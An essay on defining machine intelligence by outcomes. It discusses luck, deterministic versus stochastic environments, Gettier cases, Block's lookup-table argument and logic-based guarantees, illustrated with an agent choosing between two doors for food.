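| 1 | 3 | 0.009 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 3 |

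Always opening the left-hand door still gives 2.7 meals on average, as it did before the rewriting. The agent that always opens the right-hand door is ahead in four of the eight environments. Those four have a combined probability of 2.8%, the same as its chance of being ahead after three days in the stochastic version. Without the probabilities, the two policies would look equally good, since each is ahead in four environments.

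Hutter states the general result that the probability of a sequence of observations, given the agent's actions, is the sum of the probabilities of all the deterministic environments that would produce those observations in response to those actions. The best actions are the same whether we describe the environment with a single probability distribution over observations or as one of many deterministic environments, each with its own probability. He adds that such a distribution can mean that the environment really behaves randomly, that it is deterministic and we have only partial information about which environment it is, or some combination of the two. He calls it a difficult question whether truly random processes exist at all, though he thinks quantum physics comes very close.

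*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) uses the same idea as a practical tool. It describes an environment by a function that takes the current state, the agent's action and a random number between 0 and 1, and returns the next state. In the doors example, the food is on the left if the number is at most 0.9. The whole list of random numbers is drawn before the agent starts and treated as a hidden part of the initial state. Every later step is then deterministic, and every policy keeps its expected performance.

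They can then test many policies on the same sample of lists, so that no policy does better just because it got more favorable numbers. They used this method to search for a policy that could ride a simulated bicycle. Luck can still affect the search, because a policy may happen to suit the lists in the sample. Their guarantee against this requires more lists when the policies being compared are more varied, because a more varied set is more likely to include one that suits the sample by chance, much as one of 1,000 guessers will often get ten coin tosses right.

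The rewriting preserves averages, but it also adds facts that the original environment did not contain. Imagine a machine with two buttons, each of which pays out half the time. In one rewriting, a single coin flip makes either both buttons pay or neither. In another, heads makes one button pay and tails the other. Each button still pays half the time in both. But when a player presses a button and wins, the other button would also have paid under the first rewriting and not under the second, so the player's choice mattered only under the second. The choice of rewriting can therefore affect whether a particular success counts as lucky. Ng and Jordan note that there are often many ways to write the function, and that the choice can affect how well their method works.

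A single deterministic environment cannot generally replace a stochastic one. For example, it cannot reproduce the average of 0.9 meals a day, because on any one day it gives either a meal or nothing. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result about converting agents and environments one by one between a fully deterministic framework and a fully stochastic one without changing which agent does better. If all rewards are whole numbers, no non-trivial conversion exists in either direction. They don't know whether this holds when fractional rewards are allowed. The result does not contradict the rewriting, which replaces each stochastic environment with many deterministic ones, but it is a good reason not to treat the restriction as a harmless simplification.

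### Luck without chance

On a single morning, the two-door example has two possible deterministic environments, one with the food on the left and one with the food on the right. Opening the left-hand door succeeds only in the first. An agent that cannot tell the two environments apart is guessing, so it can still succeed by luck even though nothing in either is random.

The argument from the 1,000 identical agents therefore still applies when the food is fixed in advance, on the left for 900 of them and on the right for 100. If they know only these proportions, all of them open the left-hand door, and the definition again separates the 900 that find food from the 100 that don't. A defender of the definition can correctly reply that this is consistent, because the agents are no longer in the same environment. But success then depends on both the agent and its doors, and the definition was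 supposed to describe the agent.

Unlike chance, ignorance can end. If the food stays behind the same door, an agent that opens the wrong door on Monday can open the other one on Tuesday, so luck affects only one meal. But a deterministic environment can still be unpredictable. If the food is moved each day according to a patternless list of thirty hiding places written at the start of the month, watching for twenty-nine days will not reveal the thirtieth place.

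In an earlier version of the paper, Dobrev (2022) considers an agent that looks for a deterministic explanation of a world with randomness. The agent can always find a program that reproduces the random results so far, but the program will soon stop matching new results, and the agent will need another. Dobrev calls this kind of description "very ungainly" and adds a second language in which worlds can include dice. He believes that both languages lead to the same definition of AI, though he says he cannot prove it. He also thinks the second gives a far more efficient program, except in very simple deterministic worlds.

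Ignorance matters even when an agent can fully observe its current state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) studies agents that train under a limited number of conditions and then face new ones. It shows that limited training turns even a fully observed task into a partially observed one, because the agent can't tell from its training which environment it is now in. The paper's algorithm, which accounts for this uncertainty, generalized significantly better than existing methods on Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels.

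An agent can also be ignorant of what follows from things it knows. In a chess puzzle, the solver can see the whole board and knows all the rules. If there are 30 legal moves and only one forces mate, a beginner who picks a move without working anything out may still pick the right one. That success is lucky in the ordinary sense, even though the position contains no chance and no hidden information.

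### Poker and the skill of handling risk

Some tasks seem to need chance, because handling risk is the skill they test. Poker is one, and *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* includes it among the environments in which its ideal agent should behave optimally. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes perhaps the most common view of intelligence as the ability to operate successfully in uncertain environments. A definition that excluded poker would leave out something people normally count as intelligence.

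A deterministic environment can still represent risk as ignorance of a fixed state. In poker, the deck is in one of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders before anybody bets, and if the opponents follow deterministic policies, the rest of the game depends only on what the player does. Backgammon players roll dice during the game, but a hidden list of rolls made beforehand would look the same to them. Alexander and Pedersen point out that many supposedly stochastic agents and environments are deterministic programs with pseudo-random number generators. A poker program that shuffles this way is already deterministic, and its players still have to handle just as much risk.

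Risk remains in Alexander's framework too, although everything in it is deterministic. He compares an agent with a copy of itself that stops playing once it has earned a certain total reward. Stopping early cannot help if environments never give negative rewards, but if they sometimes do, the agent that continues may earn more or lose what it has. Alexander concludes that which agent is more intelligent should depend on how averse to risk we are.

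So the reply keeps poker, but it does not avoid averaging. Suppose a player will win the hand if the next card is a heart and lose otherwise. The pot holds $100, and staying in costs her $20. Of the 46 cards she has not seen, 9 are hearts. If there is no more betting, staying in gains her on average (9 × $100 − 37 × $20)/46, or about $3.48, so it is the better decision. But the next card is already fixed. If a tester judges her decision only in the deterministic environment she is actually in, staying in will be a mistake for 37 of the 46 possible cards, and someone who folds out of timidity will usually appear to have played better. To give her credit for her decision, the tester has to average over all 46 cards, weighted equally, which is expected performance again. A tester who wants to avoid probabilities has to represent what the player knew in another way, such as with a theory of which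 decks are possible.

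## Good decisions taken for bad reasons

Suppose a keeper puts food behind the left-hand door every morning, and an agent's left hand itches every morning. The agent takes an itching hand as a sign of which way to go, so it opens the left-hand door and eats. It will keep finding the food as long as the food stays on the left and the itch stays in its left hand.

The remedies for luck don't affect this agent, just as they didn't affect the superstitious agent that trusted left-hand doors. Restricting the definition to deterministic environments doesn't help, because chance plays no part. Averaging over repeated trials doesn't help either, because the agent already eats every day.

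A defender of the definition could reply that a method that never fails is a good method. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what is wrong with following the itch, and the explanation depends on what would happen in situations that never arise. The food has no effect on the itch, so if the keeper moved the food to the right, this agent would still open the left-hand door. An agent that found the food by smell would open the right-hand one.

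The agent may even have a good reason and not use it. After finding 99 meals behind the left-hand door, it has excellent evidence about the hundredth morning, and it would be reasoning well if it opened that door because of those meals. But this agent chooses only by which hand itches, and would open the right-hand door if its right hand itched instead. The reason that matters is the one the agent actually acted on. Asking the agent isn't a reliable way to identify that reason, because people and AI systems sometimes give explanations that don't match their actions.

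### Three faults

A decision can be based on a false belief. Suppose an agent believes that the keeper is left-handed and that left-handed keepers always use the left-hand door. It concludes that the food is on the left. The inference is valid and the conclusion is true, but the keeper is right-handed.

A good decision can also rest on an invalid inference from true beliefs. For example, an agent knows that some left-hand doors have food behind them and that this is a left-hand door, and concludes that there is food behind this one. Both beliefs would still be true if the food were behind the right-hand door, so they don't support the conclusion.

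Sometimes two errors cancel. For example, an agent might be in a corridor of ten doors where food is always behind door 7. A notice correctly gives the number of the door minus 3 as 4, so the agent has to solve x − 3 = 4. It moves the 3 to the other side but forgets to change the sign, which gives x = 4 − 3. Then it adds instead of subtracting, gets 7, and finds the food. If a teacher corrects only the second error, the agent will calculate 4 − 3 = 1, go to door 1 and find nothing. By the outcome-based definition, the agent is then less intelligent, even though it has become better at subtraction.

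An agent that made both errors every time would be harder to judge. Given x + 3 = 10, it would write x = 10 + 3, subtract where it should add, and get 7 again. It would solve every equation of these two kinds, and one could say that it has a correct method in which the plus and minus signs have swapped meanings. Its mistake would show only if somebody asked it to calculate 4 − 3 outside an equation. If it made each error only now and then, its right answer would just be luck.

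The itch is an irrelevant cue because it doesn't depend on where the food is. If the food were on the right, the smell would come from the right, but the itch would still be in the left hand. This difference appears only when we consider other environments. In this environment, the probability that the food is on the left is 1 whatever the agent learns, so if a cue were relevant only when learning about it changed that probability, the smell would be irrelevant too.

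### Beliefs that are true by accident

The most similar problem in philosophy is about knowledge. Many philosophers had defined knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two counterexamples. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he has never counted them. His belief is true and justified, but he does not know that it is true.

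In the second, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or their friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown really is in Barcelona.

Both cases involve the first of the three faults, a valid inference from a false belief. Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and is then also justified in believing whatever they validly deduce from it. He could not have used an invalid inference or an itching hand, because the resulting belief would not have been justified.

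The analogy with intelligence also fails here. Suppose a trustworthy colleague has told an agent that Tom puts out the food and always uses the left-hand door. Tom retired last month, but his successor happens to use the same door. Every morning the agent opens the left-hand door because it falsely believes that Tom has been there. It may not know where the food is, in Gettier's sense, but it has done nothing stupid. Russell and Norvig, who judge a choice by the agent's evidence, would call its decision rational. A false belief therefore counts against an agent's intelligence only if the agent should have known better, as the superstitious agent probably should have.

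Navarro (2015), in *No achievement beyond intention*, discusses two later cases that help separate bad reasons from luck. Nora mistakes a shaggy dog in a field for a sheep, and so believes there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog. Barney looks at a real barn and believes he is seeing a barn, but he doesn't know that the county is full of fake barn fronts, any of which he would also have taken for a barn. Most philosophers who study knowledge say that neither of them knows. Nora's mistake is of the same kind as Smith's. Barney made no mistake and was only lucky in where he stopped to look. He resembles an agent that doesn't know which deterministic environment it is in and happens to be in the one that suits its method.

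### Accurate and apt

The philosopher Ernest Sosa treats beliefs as attempts that can be assessed like an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. *Epistemic Explanations*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Sosa's book of the same name, gives an example of a shot that is accurate and adroit but not apt. An archer shoots skilfully, an unexpected wind blows the arrow off course, and another wind blows it back on.

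The two winds resemble the two errors in the corridor, but they come from outside the archer, whose shooting was faultless. The agent in the corridor made both errors itself. Sosa's terms keep these cases apart:

| Case | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that finds the food by smell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Archer and the two winds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smith and the ten coins | Yes | Yes | No |
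| Agent whose two errors cancel by luck | Yes | No | No |
| Agent with the itching hand | Yes | No | No |

An outcome-based definition uses only the first column. Its critics seem to want aptness, which is success explained by the agent's competence. 3:16 AM's *the virtue epistemologist* points out that archers in a competition, unlike hunters, have little choice over which shots to take, so their judgement of risk hardly affects how well they perform. An agent choosing between doors is more like the hunter, because choosing a door is its whole performance.

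The answer then depends on what counts as a competence. The agent with the itching hand finds the food reliably, so one could say that it has a competence for finding food and that each meal shows it. Navarro's partial answer is that a reliable process isn't an ability unless it is under the person's control, which rules out a heartbeat or a recurring tic. He argues that only intentional actions and their intended effects can be achievements. If the itch simply makes the agent's arm jerk towards the left-hand door, then getting the food is not an achievement.

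That answer doesn't cover the agent as first described, which opens the door in order to eat and chooses it by consulting its hand. One could say instead that the agent can open left-hand doors but cannot find food wherever the food is. John Greco, another philosopher in this debate, similarly says that Barney can recognize barns but cannot tell real ones from fakes by their fronts. Duncan Pritchard objects that such finely drawn abilities are ad hoc and unlike the ones people ordinarily talk about. His objection is weaker in the door case, because finding food is an ordinary ability and the agent would fail at it as soon as the food moved. But the food doesn't actually move, so aptness, like relevance, depends on other environments.

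### Ryle on habit

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) instead distinguishes habit from intelligent action. A person acting from habit repeats an action without attending to it, while a person acting intelligently pays attention, corrects mistakes and does the thing differently next time if it went badly. Ryle thought that we find the difference by looking at what the person does, and would do, on other occasions. He did not think it lay in a hidden piece of reasoning before the act.

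Acting for a bad reason, as the agent with the itching hand does, is different from acting from habit. An animal that has learned over many mornings that the food is on the left may go there from habit, and its habit has a good basis. An agent that examined its hand every morning, compared today's itch with yesterday's, and refined its theory of itches would not be acting from mere habit, but its reason would still be bad.

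Ryle's view would still reveal the itching hand as a bad reason in most cases, because it also covers what an agent would do in other circumstances. Ryle treated mental properties as dispositions, like the brittleness of glass. To call glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, without saying why. On this view, two agents that would do the same things in all circumstances cannot differ in intelligence.

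### Block's lookup table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that they can. He defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. His target is a definition based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The argument can be set out in five steps:

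1. According to the definition, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types is intelligent, at least in conversation.
2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a large team could in principle list every one in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine that stores this list and looks up its replies has the capacity.
4. The machine is not intelligent.
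5. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block suggests that the team might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give.

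Block tried to make the definition in step 1 as strong as possible. Passing one test is not enough, since judges are easy to fool and a pass can be an accident. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines, matched keywords to stock replies, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Defining intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly would exclude people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. They still have the capacity to reply sensibly, so Block defines intelligence as that capacity.

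The obvious objection to step 2 is that nobody could make the list. By Block's rough figures, there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation uses about 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because the definition is supposed to tell us what intelligence is. This is a fair argument against a definition. The table is also practical in a small enough task. At the two doors, if the agent observes only whether it found food, a table of 1,023 lines gives an action for every possible record over ten mornings. The table can make the same choices as any deterministic agent there, however cleverly that agent worked them out.

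The machine's limits don't refute step 3. A table written last year contains nothing about this week's news, but an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. The table covers only an hour of conversation, but the team could write a longer one for any given length of test, and people also can't converse for 500 years.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to the people who wrote the replies. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. He claims only that at least one method, looking up replies that somebody else has composed, does not count as intelligence. He accepts that a machine built to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as children have theirs even when their parents have worked to develop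 it. He would also call Martians intelligent if they turned out to process information very differently from people.

Block supports this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but he is merely copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, we stop taking his moves as evidence of his intelligence. The story shows convincingly that ordinary judgements of intelligence depend partly on how a performance is produced. But Jones is easier to dismiss than the table, because he needs the grandmasters during the game, while the table would keep replying even if everyone who wrote it were dead. Without the grandmasters Jones would play badly, so a behavioural definition can exclude him too.

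Block cannot say what the machine lacks, which is a weakness. He speaks of a "richness" of processing that might have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he would like to say more. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it applies to paper clips, and who doesn't need a definition of his own to do so. He is right that the refutation doesn't require one, but this gives little help with less extreme cases.

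The table also has none of the three faults. It holds no false belief, draws no invalid inference, and responds to the right cue, which is what the judge has typed. It has no reasons of its own, good or bad. Block's argument therefore does not show directly that an intelligent decision needs good reasons. But someone who objects to the itching hand can use its more general premise that identical behaviour can come from processes that deserve different amounts of credit.

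Some have tried to keep the definition by adding a condition. Legg and Hutter report David Dowe's proposal that a system must also have a compressed representation of its subject, which rules out a giant table. Block considers a similar condition, that the system must avoid an exponential explosion of search. He replies that anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion, because it is a condition on how the system works inside. He also doubts that it is enough. A computer could reproduce what a philosopher types by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. It could run for a year on the same equations without an explosion, and he would not call it intelligent. His intuition seems less secure here, since the simulated particles would go through everything that the philosopher's brain goes through.

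### The case for ignoring the inside

Block's argument applies to Legg and Hutter's definition, as they accept, because their formula depends on the agent only through its policy. A table and a reasoning agent that give the same action after every record have the same policy, and therefore the same universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. A machine with a high score can solve a huge range of problems, which is what they wanted to measure. They give a similar answer to John Searle, who argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. If understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, they reply, their measure already reflects it, since it covers all such situations. If it makes no difference anywhere, they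 don't see how to define it or why it should matter in practice.

This is a strong position. People attribute intelligence to each other, and to dogs and crows, without inspecting their brains. A criterion that depends on a system's internal workings also risks favouring processes that resemble human thought. And someone who needs a problem solved is no worse off if the solution comes from a lookup table.

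Legg and Hutter's definition also distinguishes the agent that follows its itching hand from the one that follows its nose. The two produce the same history when the food is on the left, but their policies differ, and the first agent scores lower because it goes hungry in the mirror-image environment. The definition cannot distinguish two agents with the same policy, and Legg and Hutter see no need for it to.

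Their reply is less helpful to someone who has to test an agent. It assumes that the agent has a high score, which a tester doesn't know if she has tried it in only a few environments. If she learns that the agent chooses doors by its itching hand, she can predict a failure she hasn't seen. So even a person who cares only about performance has a reason to examine how the agent makes decisions, unless she can test it in every environment.

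### Intelligence without rationality

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo (2022) defends a behavioural account on different grounds. He wants a concept that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers can share, so it must not favour one species, one kind of origin or one kind of internal mechanism. It should also stay close to how scientists already use the word and be useful in ways that related concepts aren't. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is often enough general (appropriate in many different circumstances), flexible (changing appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain), goal-directed, and adaptive (changing appropriately based on past experience). He excludes systems that show these features only once or a few times, if luck or coincidence is a better explanation.

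Coelho Mollo offers this as a working characterization, not a strict definition, which changes how Block's argument applies. He holds that a lookup table for all possible behaviour could not exist under the actual laws of nature, and he expects any working characterization to fail in such contrived cases. He thinks it needs only to be useful for real animals and machines. Block had anticipated a defence of this kind, and said it would carry some weight if anyone had given a reason to think that a behavioural concept of intelligence would help science. Coelho Mollo's reason is that the concept lets several sciences study the same thing without first agreeing on what produces it. That is a sensible reason, but it means that his account no longer competes with Block's claim about what intelligence is.

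He then separates intelligence from two neighbouring concepts:

- Cognition covers the internal processes that help to guide behaviour, including perception, memory and automatic responses. Even bacteria and plants might have it.
- Rationality has two meanings. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that a system forms its beliefs by deliberation and reasoning. Economists and evolutionary biologists mean that its behaviour comes close to the best possible according to some model, however it arises. Both meanings involve a standard that the system can fail to meet.

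Intelligence demands more than cognition, but a system can be intelligent without meeting the standards of rationality. A system can also be rational in one narrow area without being intelligent. Coelho Mollo's examples are Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which chose winning moves at chess and Go but could do nothing else.

Given these distinctions, the complaint about bad reasons is a complaint about rationality in the philosophers' sense. The agent with the itching hand is irrational in that sense, but its behaviour at the two doors is perfectly rational in the economists' sense, since no other behaviour would do better. The agent is not intelligent, because its behaviour is not general, flexible or adaptive, but its bad reason is not the cause. An agent that could only follow the smell of food to a door would also lack generality.

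The account would call an agent intelligent if its behaviour was general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive but rested partly on false beliefs. This fits how people talk about intelligence. Navigators who believed that the sun and stars revolve around the earth could still use them to cross oceans, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for that belief. It is harder to imagine an agent whose reasons were all bad but whose behaviour stayed appropriate whenever its circumstances changed. So Coelho Mollo can say that his account already limits, in practice, how bad an intelligent agent's reasons can be, and needs no separate requirement about reasons.

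His account is less purely behavioural than it looks. To exclude lucky successes, an observer has to judge whether coincidence explains them better, which is a judgement about causes. The observer also has to decide which goals the system "plausibly possesses", because behaviour is goal-directed only in relation to some goal. Block makes a similar point about action in general. In Block's example, a series of movements could be throwing if one mental cause produced them, or a dance to get the ants off if another did.

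### Many reasons for the same behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical answer to the question of how much behaviour can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals. The intentional stance is Dennett's name for explaining a system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. They imagine an observer who knows a system's entire policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it has never received. The observer looks for an imaginary environment and a condition for success under which this policy has the highest possible probability of succeeding at least once. The environment represents the agent's beliefs about the world, and the condition represents its goal. The agent gets no signal when it succeeds.

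They find that every policy is the best one for some pairing of beliefs and goal, although the pairing may be trivial. If success is certain whatever an agent does, for example, every policy is optimal. More surprisingly, every deterministic policy has a pairing for which it is better than every alternative, and no other policy does. A policy that includes random choices is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its probability of success is an average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, the policies in it must be equally good, so the mixture can't be the only best one.

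For any deterministic policy, one can invent an environment in which deviating from it removes any further chance of success. Take the policy of opening the left-hand door every morning. Suppose the agent believes that somebody secretly tosses a coin after each choice, and that heads brings success as long as the agent has never opened the right-hand door. If it always opens the left-hand door, its probability of success is 1. If it first opens the right-hand door on the third morning, it has had only two useful tosses, and its probability of success is 3/4. If it waits until the eleventh morning, it has had ten, and the probability is 1,023/1,024. Every deviation lowers the probability of success, so always opening the left-hand door is the unique optimum.

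As McGregor and colleagues say, nobody would explain a real agent like this, but many pairings of belief and goal can fit the same policy, and some are quite ordinary. On a single morning, opening the left-hand door is the best choice for an agent that believes the food is on the left and wants to eat. It is also best for one that believes the food is on the right and wants to fast, or one that believes there is an alarm behind the right-hand door and wants quiet. If the food is on the left, the first agent's belief is true and the second's is false. The second agent has also failed to get what it wanted, although a tester who counts reaching the food as success will record one.

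McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If an agent is a system that acts optimally for some goal, every deterministic system qualifies, so an observer cannot use behaviour to tell which deterministic systems are agents. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. They usually assume that they know the environment, and even then the behaviour often fits several goals. Here the observer also has to infer the agent's beliefs.

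Some explanations of an agent's behaviour are better than others. An observer who sees an agent go to the food will prefer "it wants to eat" to a story about secret coins, and will usually be right. McGregor and colleagues agree, and list the lack of any way to rank the pairings as a limitation of their framework. They suspect that the answer has to do with agents' limited memory and computing power. The theorems on world models also narrow the choice, because they assume an agent that succeeds at many different goals. But the simplest explanation isn't always the true one. "It thinks the food is on the left" is simpler than "it thinks an itching hand shows where the food is", but in the itching hand case the simpler explanation is wrong.

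Even the right pairing would not show how the agent reasons. McGregor and colleagues describe a person who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but has no belief that this number squared is 49, though both describe the same state of the world. They treat these as one belief in their framework because they make no claim about what an agent thinks through. They suggest that information processing would matter for explaining an agent's delays and errors. In the corridor, one agent solves x − 3 = 4 correctly and another always makes the two errors that cancel. As long as every notice contains an equation of that kind, both agents have the same policy, and an outside observer could tell them apart only by something like how long each takes.

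## Judging decisions over the histories that satisfy a theory

The poker player who is waiting for a heart doesn't know which of 46 cards will come next. Instead of giving each card a probability, a tester can ask whether the player's decision would succeed whichever card comes. Staying in fails this test because it wins only if the card is a heart. Opening the left-hand door passes if what the agent knows about the doors rules out the food being on the right.

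What the agent knows can be written as a theory, a set of statements about how the environment behaves. A history satisfies the theory when every statement in the theory is true of that history. Another way to fix outcome-based definitions is to judge decisions over the histories that satisfy a theory. This is meant to deal with luck from ignorance and with success for bad reasons, and it can be combined with the restriction to deterministic environments, which excludes chance events.

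### When a theory guarantees success

A theory T guarantees an action a under the following condition:

T guarantees a ⇔ for every history h, if h satisfies T and h contains a, then h reaches the goal.

"Every history" means every history that anyone could describe, including those the actual environment cannot produce. Even if the food is always on the left, histories with the food on the right count unless T excludes them.

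Suppose a red lamp hangs over one of the two doors. On a single morning, the agent's choice, the food and the lamp can each be on the left or the right, so there are eight histories. All eight satisfy an empty theory. The agent opens the left-hand door in four of them and eats in only two of those four, so the empty theory does not guarantee that this choice leads to food. An agent that opens the left-hand door without any theory and finds the food therefore gets no credit for it.

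Now suppose the theory contains two statements, "the food is under the red lamp" and "the red lamp is on the left". The first removes the four histories in which the food and the lamp are on different sides, and the second removes two more. In one of the two remaining histories the agent opens the left-hand door and eats, and in the other it opens the right-hand door and does not eat. The theory therefore guarantees that the agent eats if it opens the left-hand door.

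Adding statements to a theory can only remove histories, so the larger theory guarantees everything the smaller one did. The verdict on an agent therefore depends heavily on how much the evaluator puts into T. If she knows that the food is on the left and includes that, T also guarantees the blind guess. If T completely describes a deterministic environment, each sequence of actions has only one history, and T guarantees the sequence exactly when it succeeds, so the definition reduces to the simplest outcome-based one.

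In longer tasks, a single early action seldom guarantees that the agent will achieve its goal, because its later actions can still prevent that. The evaluator can either judge the whole plan or add statements to T about what the agent will do next. Judging the whole plan is safer, because theories that describe the agent's own choices have some strange consequences.

### Filter and guarantee

An evaluator can use a theory to filter histories, so that only those that satisfy it count for or against the agent. She can also require the action to succeed in all of those histories.

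Counting only the histories that satisfy the theory mostly protects agents from bad luck. Under the theory that nothing falls from aircraft, the history in which a cargo door crushes the pedestrian on the Champs-Élysées doesn't count, and in the remaining histories the street is empty and he gets across. Requiring success in all the remaining histories mostly stops agents from benefiting from good luck, since getting a meal in one history isn't enough if the agent would have gone hungry in another that the theory allows.

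Filtering the histories still leaves the evaluator with the poker player's 46 possible cards, and averaging over them means measuring expected performance again. Requiring success in every remaining history needs no weights but is a much stricter standard.

### The evaluator's theory and the agent's

The blind guess passes if the evaluator uses her own knowledge of where the food is, so she needs to keep that knowledge separate from the agent's information. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a logic for doing this. It has one set of sentences for what is true at the start, another for what the agent believes at the start, and a shared set for how actions change things. The evaluator can then check whether a plan's success follows from the facts, and separately whether the agent will know that the plan has succeeded.

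In one of Belle's examples, a robot picks up a glass object and drops it. All glass is fragile, so the object breaks. But the robot does not know that the object is glass, so it does not know afterwards that the object is broken. If it checks the material before dropping the object, the object still breaks, and the robot knows that it is broken. A robot that wanted to break something and dropped this object without checking would be like the agent that guesses left, because its success would follow from the facts but not from anything it believes.

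Conversely, an agent can be certain of a plan that it cannot carry out, because Belle does not require the real world to be among those that the agent considers possible. This matters for the agent with the itching hand, whose theory contains the statements "the food is on the side of the itching hand" and "my left hand itches". These guarantee that opening the left-hand door will succeed just as well as the lamp theory does.

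The obvious further requirement is that the theory be true, and true in every history that the environment can produce, which is more than being true in the history that happened. Suppose there is a lever next to the doors. Pulling it moves the red lamp and the food to the right, while the itch stays in the left hand. The environment is still deterministic, and it has histories in which the agent pulls the lever, even if no agent ever does. In those histories the food is under the lamp but not on the side of the itching hand, so the itch theory is false. (The lamp theory now has to state that the lamp starts on the left, and what it guarantees is opening the left-hand door straight away.)

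| Agent that opens the left-hand door | Does the lamp theory guarantee the action? | Does the agent's own theory guarantee it? | Is the agent's own theory true in all histories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lamp | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows the itch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guesses | Yes | It has none | – |
| Acts from habit | Yes | It has none | – |

If the evaluator uses only the lamp theory, all four agents pass, because they all do the same thing. To exclude any of them, she has to check that the agent's own theory is true. This check works only because the lever can separate the lamp from the itch. If nothing in the environment ever separated them, both theories would be true in all its histories, and she would have to look at other environments to find a difference.

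The truth requirement also limits the filter. The theory that nothing falls from aircraft is false in the history in which the cargo door falls, so an evaluator who accepts only true theories can't use it, and no true theory guarantees that the pedestrian will reach the other side. A theory that is true in all of an environment's histories can filter out only the histories of other environments. So the same requirement that excludes the itch theory prevents her from excusing a sensible agent's bad luck. She could use reasonable but false theories to excuse failures, and true ones to credit successes. But she would have to explain what makes a false theory reasonable, and the natural explanation is that its exceptions are improbable.

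### McCarthy, Hayes and Newell

The idea that a machine should act on what follows from its knowledge is nearly as old as AI. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* describes a program that draws conclusions from a list of premises. Some of these conclusions are statements and others are commands, which the program carries out.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, based a definition of intelligence on a similar idea. They defined an entity as intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, is clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions with that model, can get more information when it needs to, and can carry out the tasks that its goals demand, within its physical limits. They did not expect all its answers to be correct. They also considered a purely behavioural definition, on which a machine is intelligent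 if it solves problems that require intelligence in people, but found it vague.

They divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the facts represented, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions. Their standard for the epistemological part is very close to a guarantee. A program's information is adequate to solve a problem if it logically implies that a certain strategy will work, which means that the strategy solves the problem in every history in which the information is true. Their reasoning program would search for a strategy that it could prove would work, and then execute it. A simpler program, the Missouri program, doesn't find proofs. The experimenter gives it the steps of a proof, and it checks them and acts if the proof is valid.

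McCarthy and Hayes knew that this kind of definition was risky. People might be wrong to think they use facts in this way, and there might be things that behave intelligently but work quite differently inside. They still considered a machine that manipulates facts the most promising approach.

They also assumed that the state of the world at one moment determines all its later states. Their paper contains a deterministic world and a test of logical consequence, but they used these to design a program, not to score agents by their guaranteed successes. Alexander's elections use deterministic environments to compare agents, but judge them by total reward, without any theory. The combined test is a reconstruction from ideas like these, and none of these researchers proposed it as a definition of intelligence.

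In *The Knowledge Level* (1981), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, argued that computer systems can be described at a level above their programs, where an agent has only a body, goals and knowledge. The agent's behaviour follows what he called the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell described this link between knowledge and action without mentioning logic or proof. People reason the same way when they expect a man to fix a car because he knows about cars. According to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), Newell is among several researchers who consider acting rationally essential to an intelligent agent.

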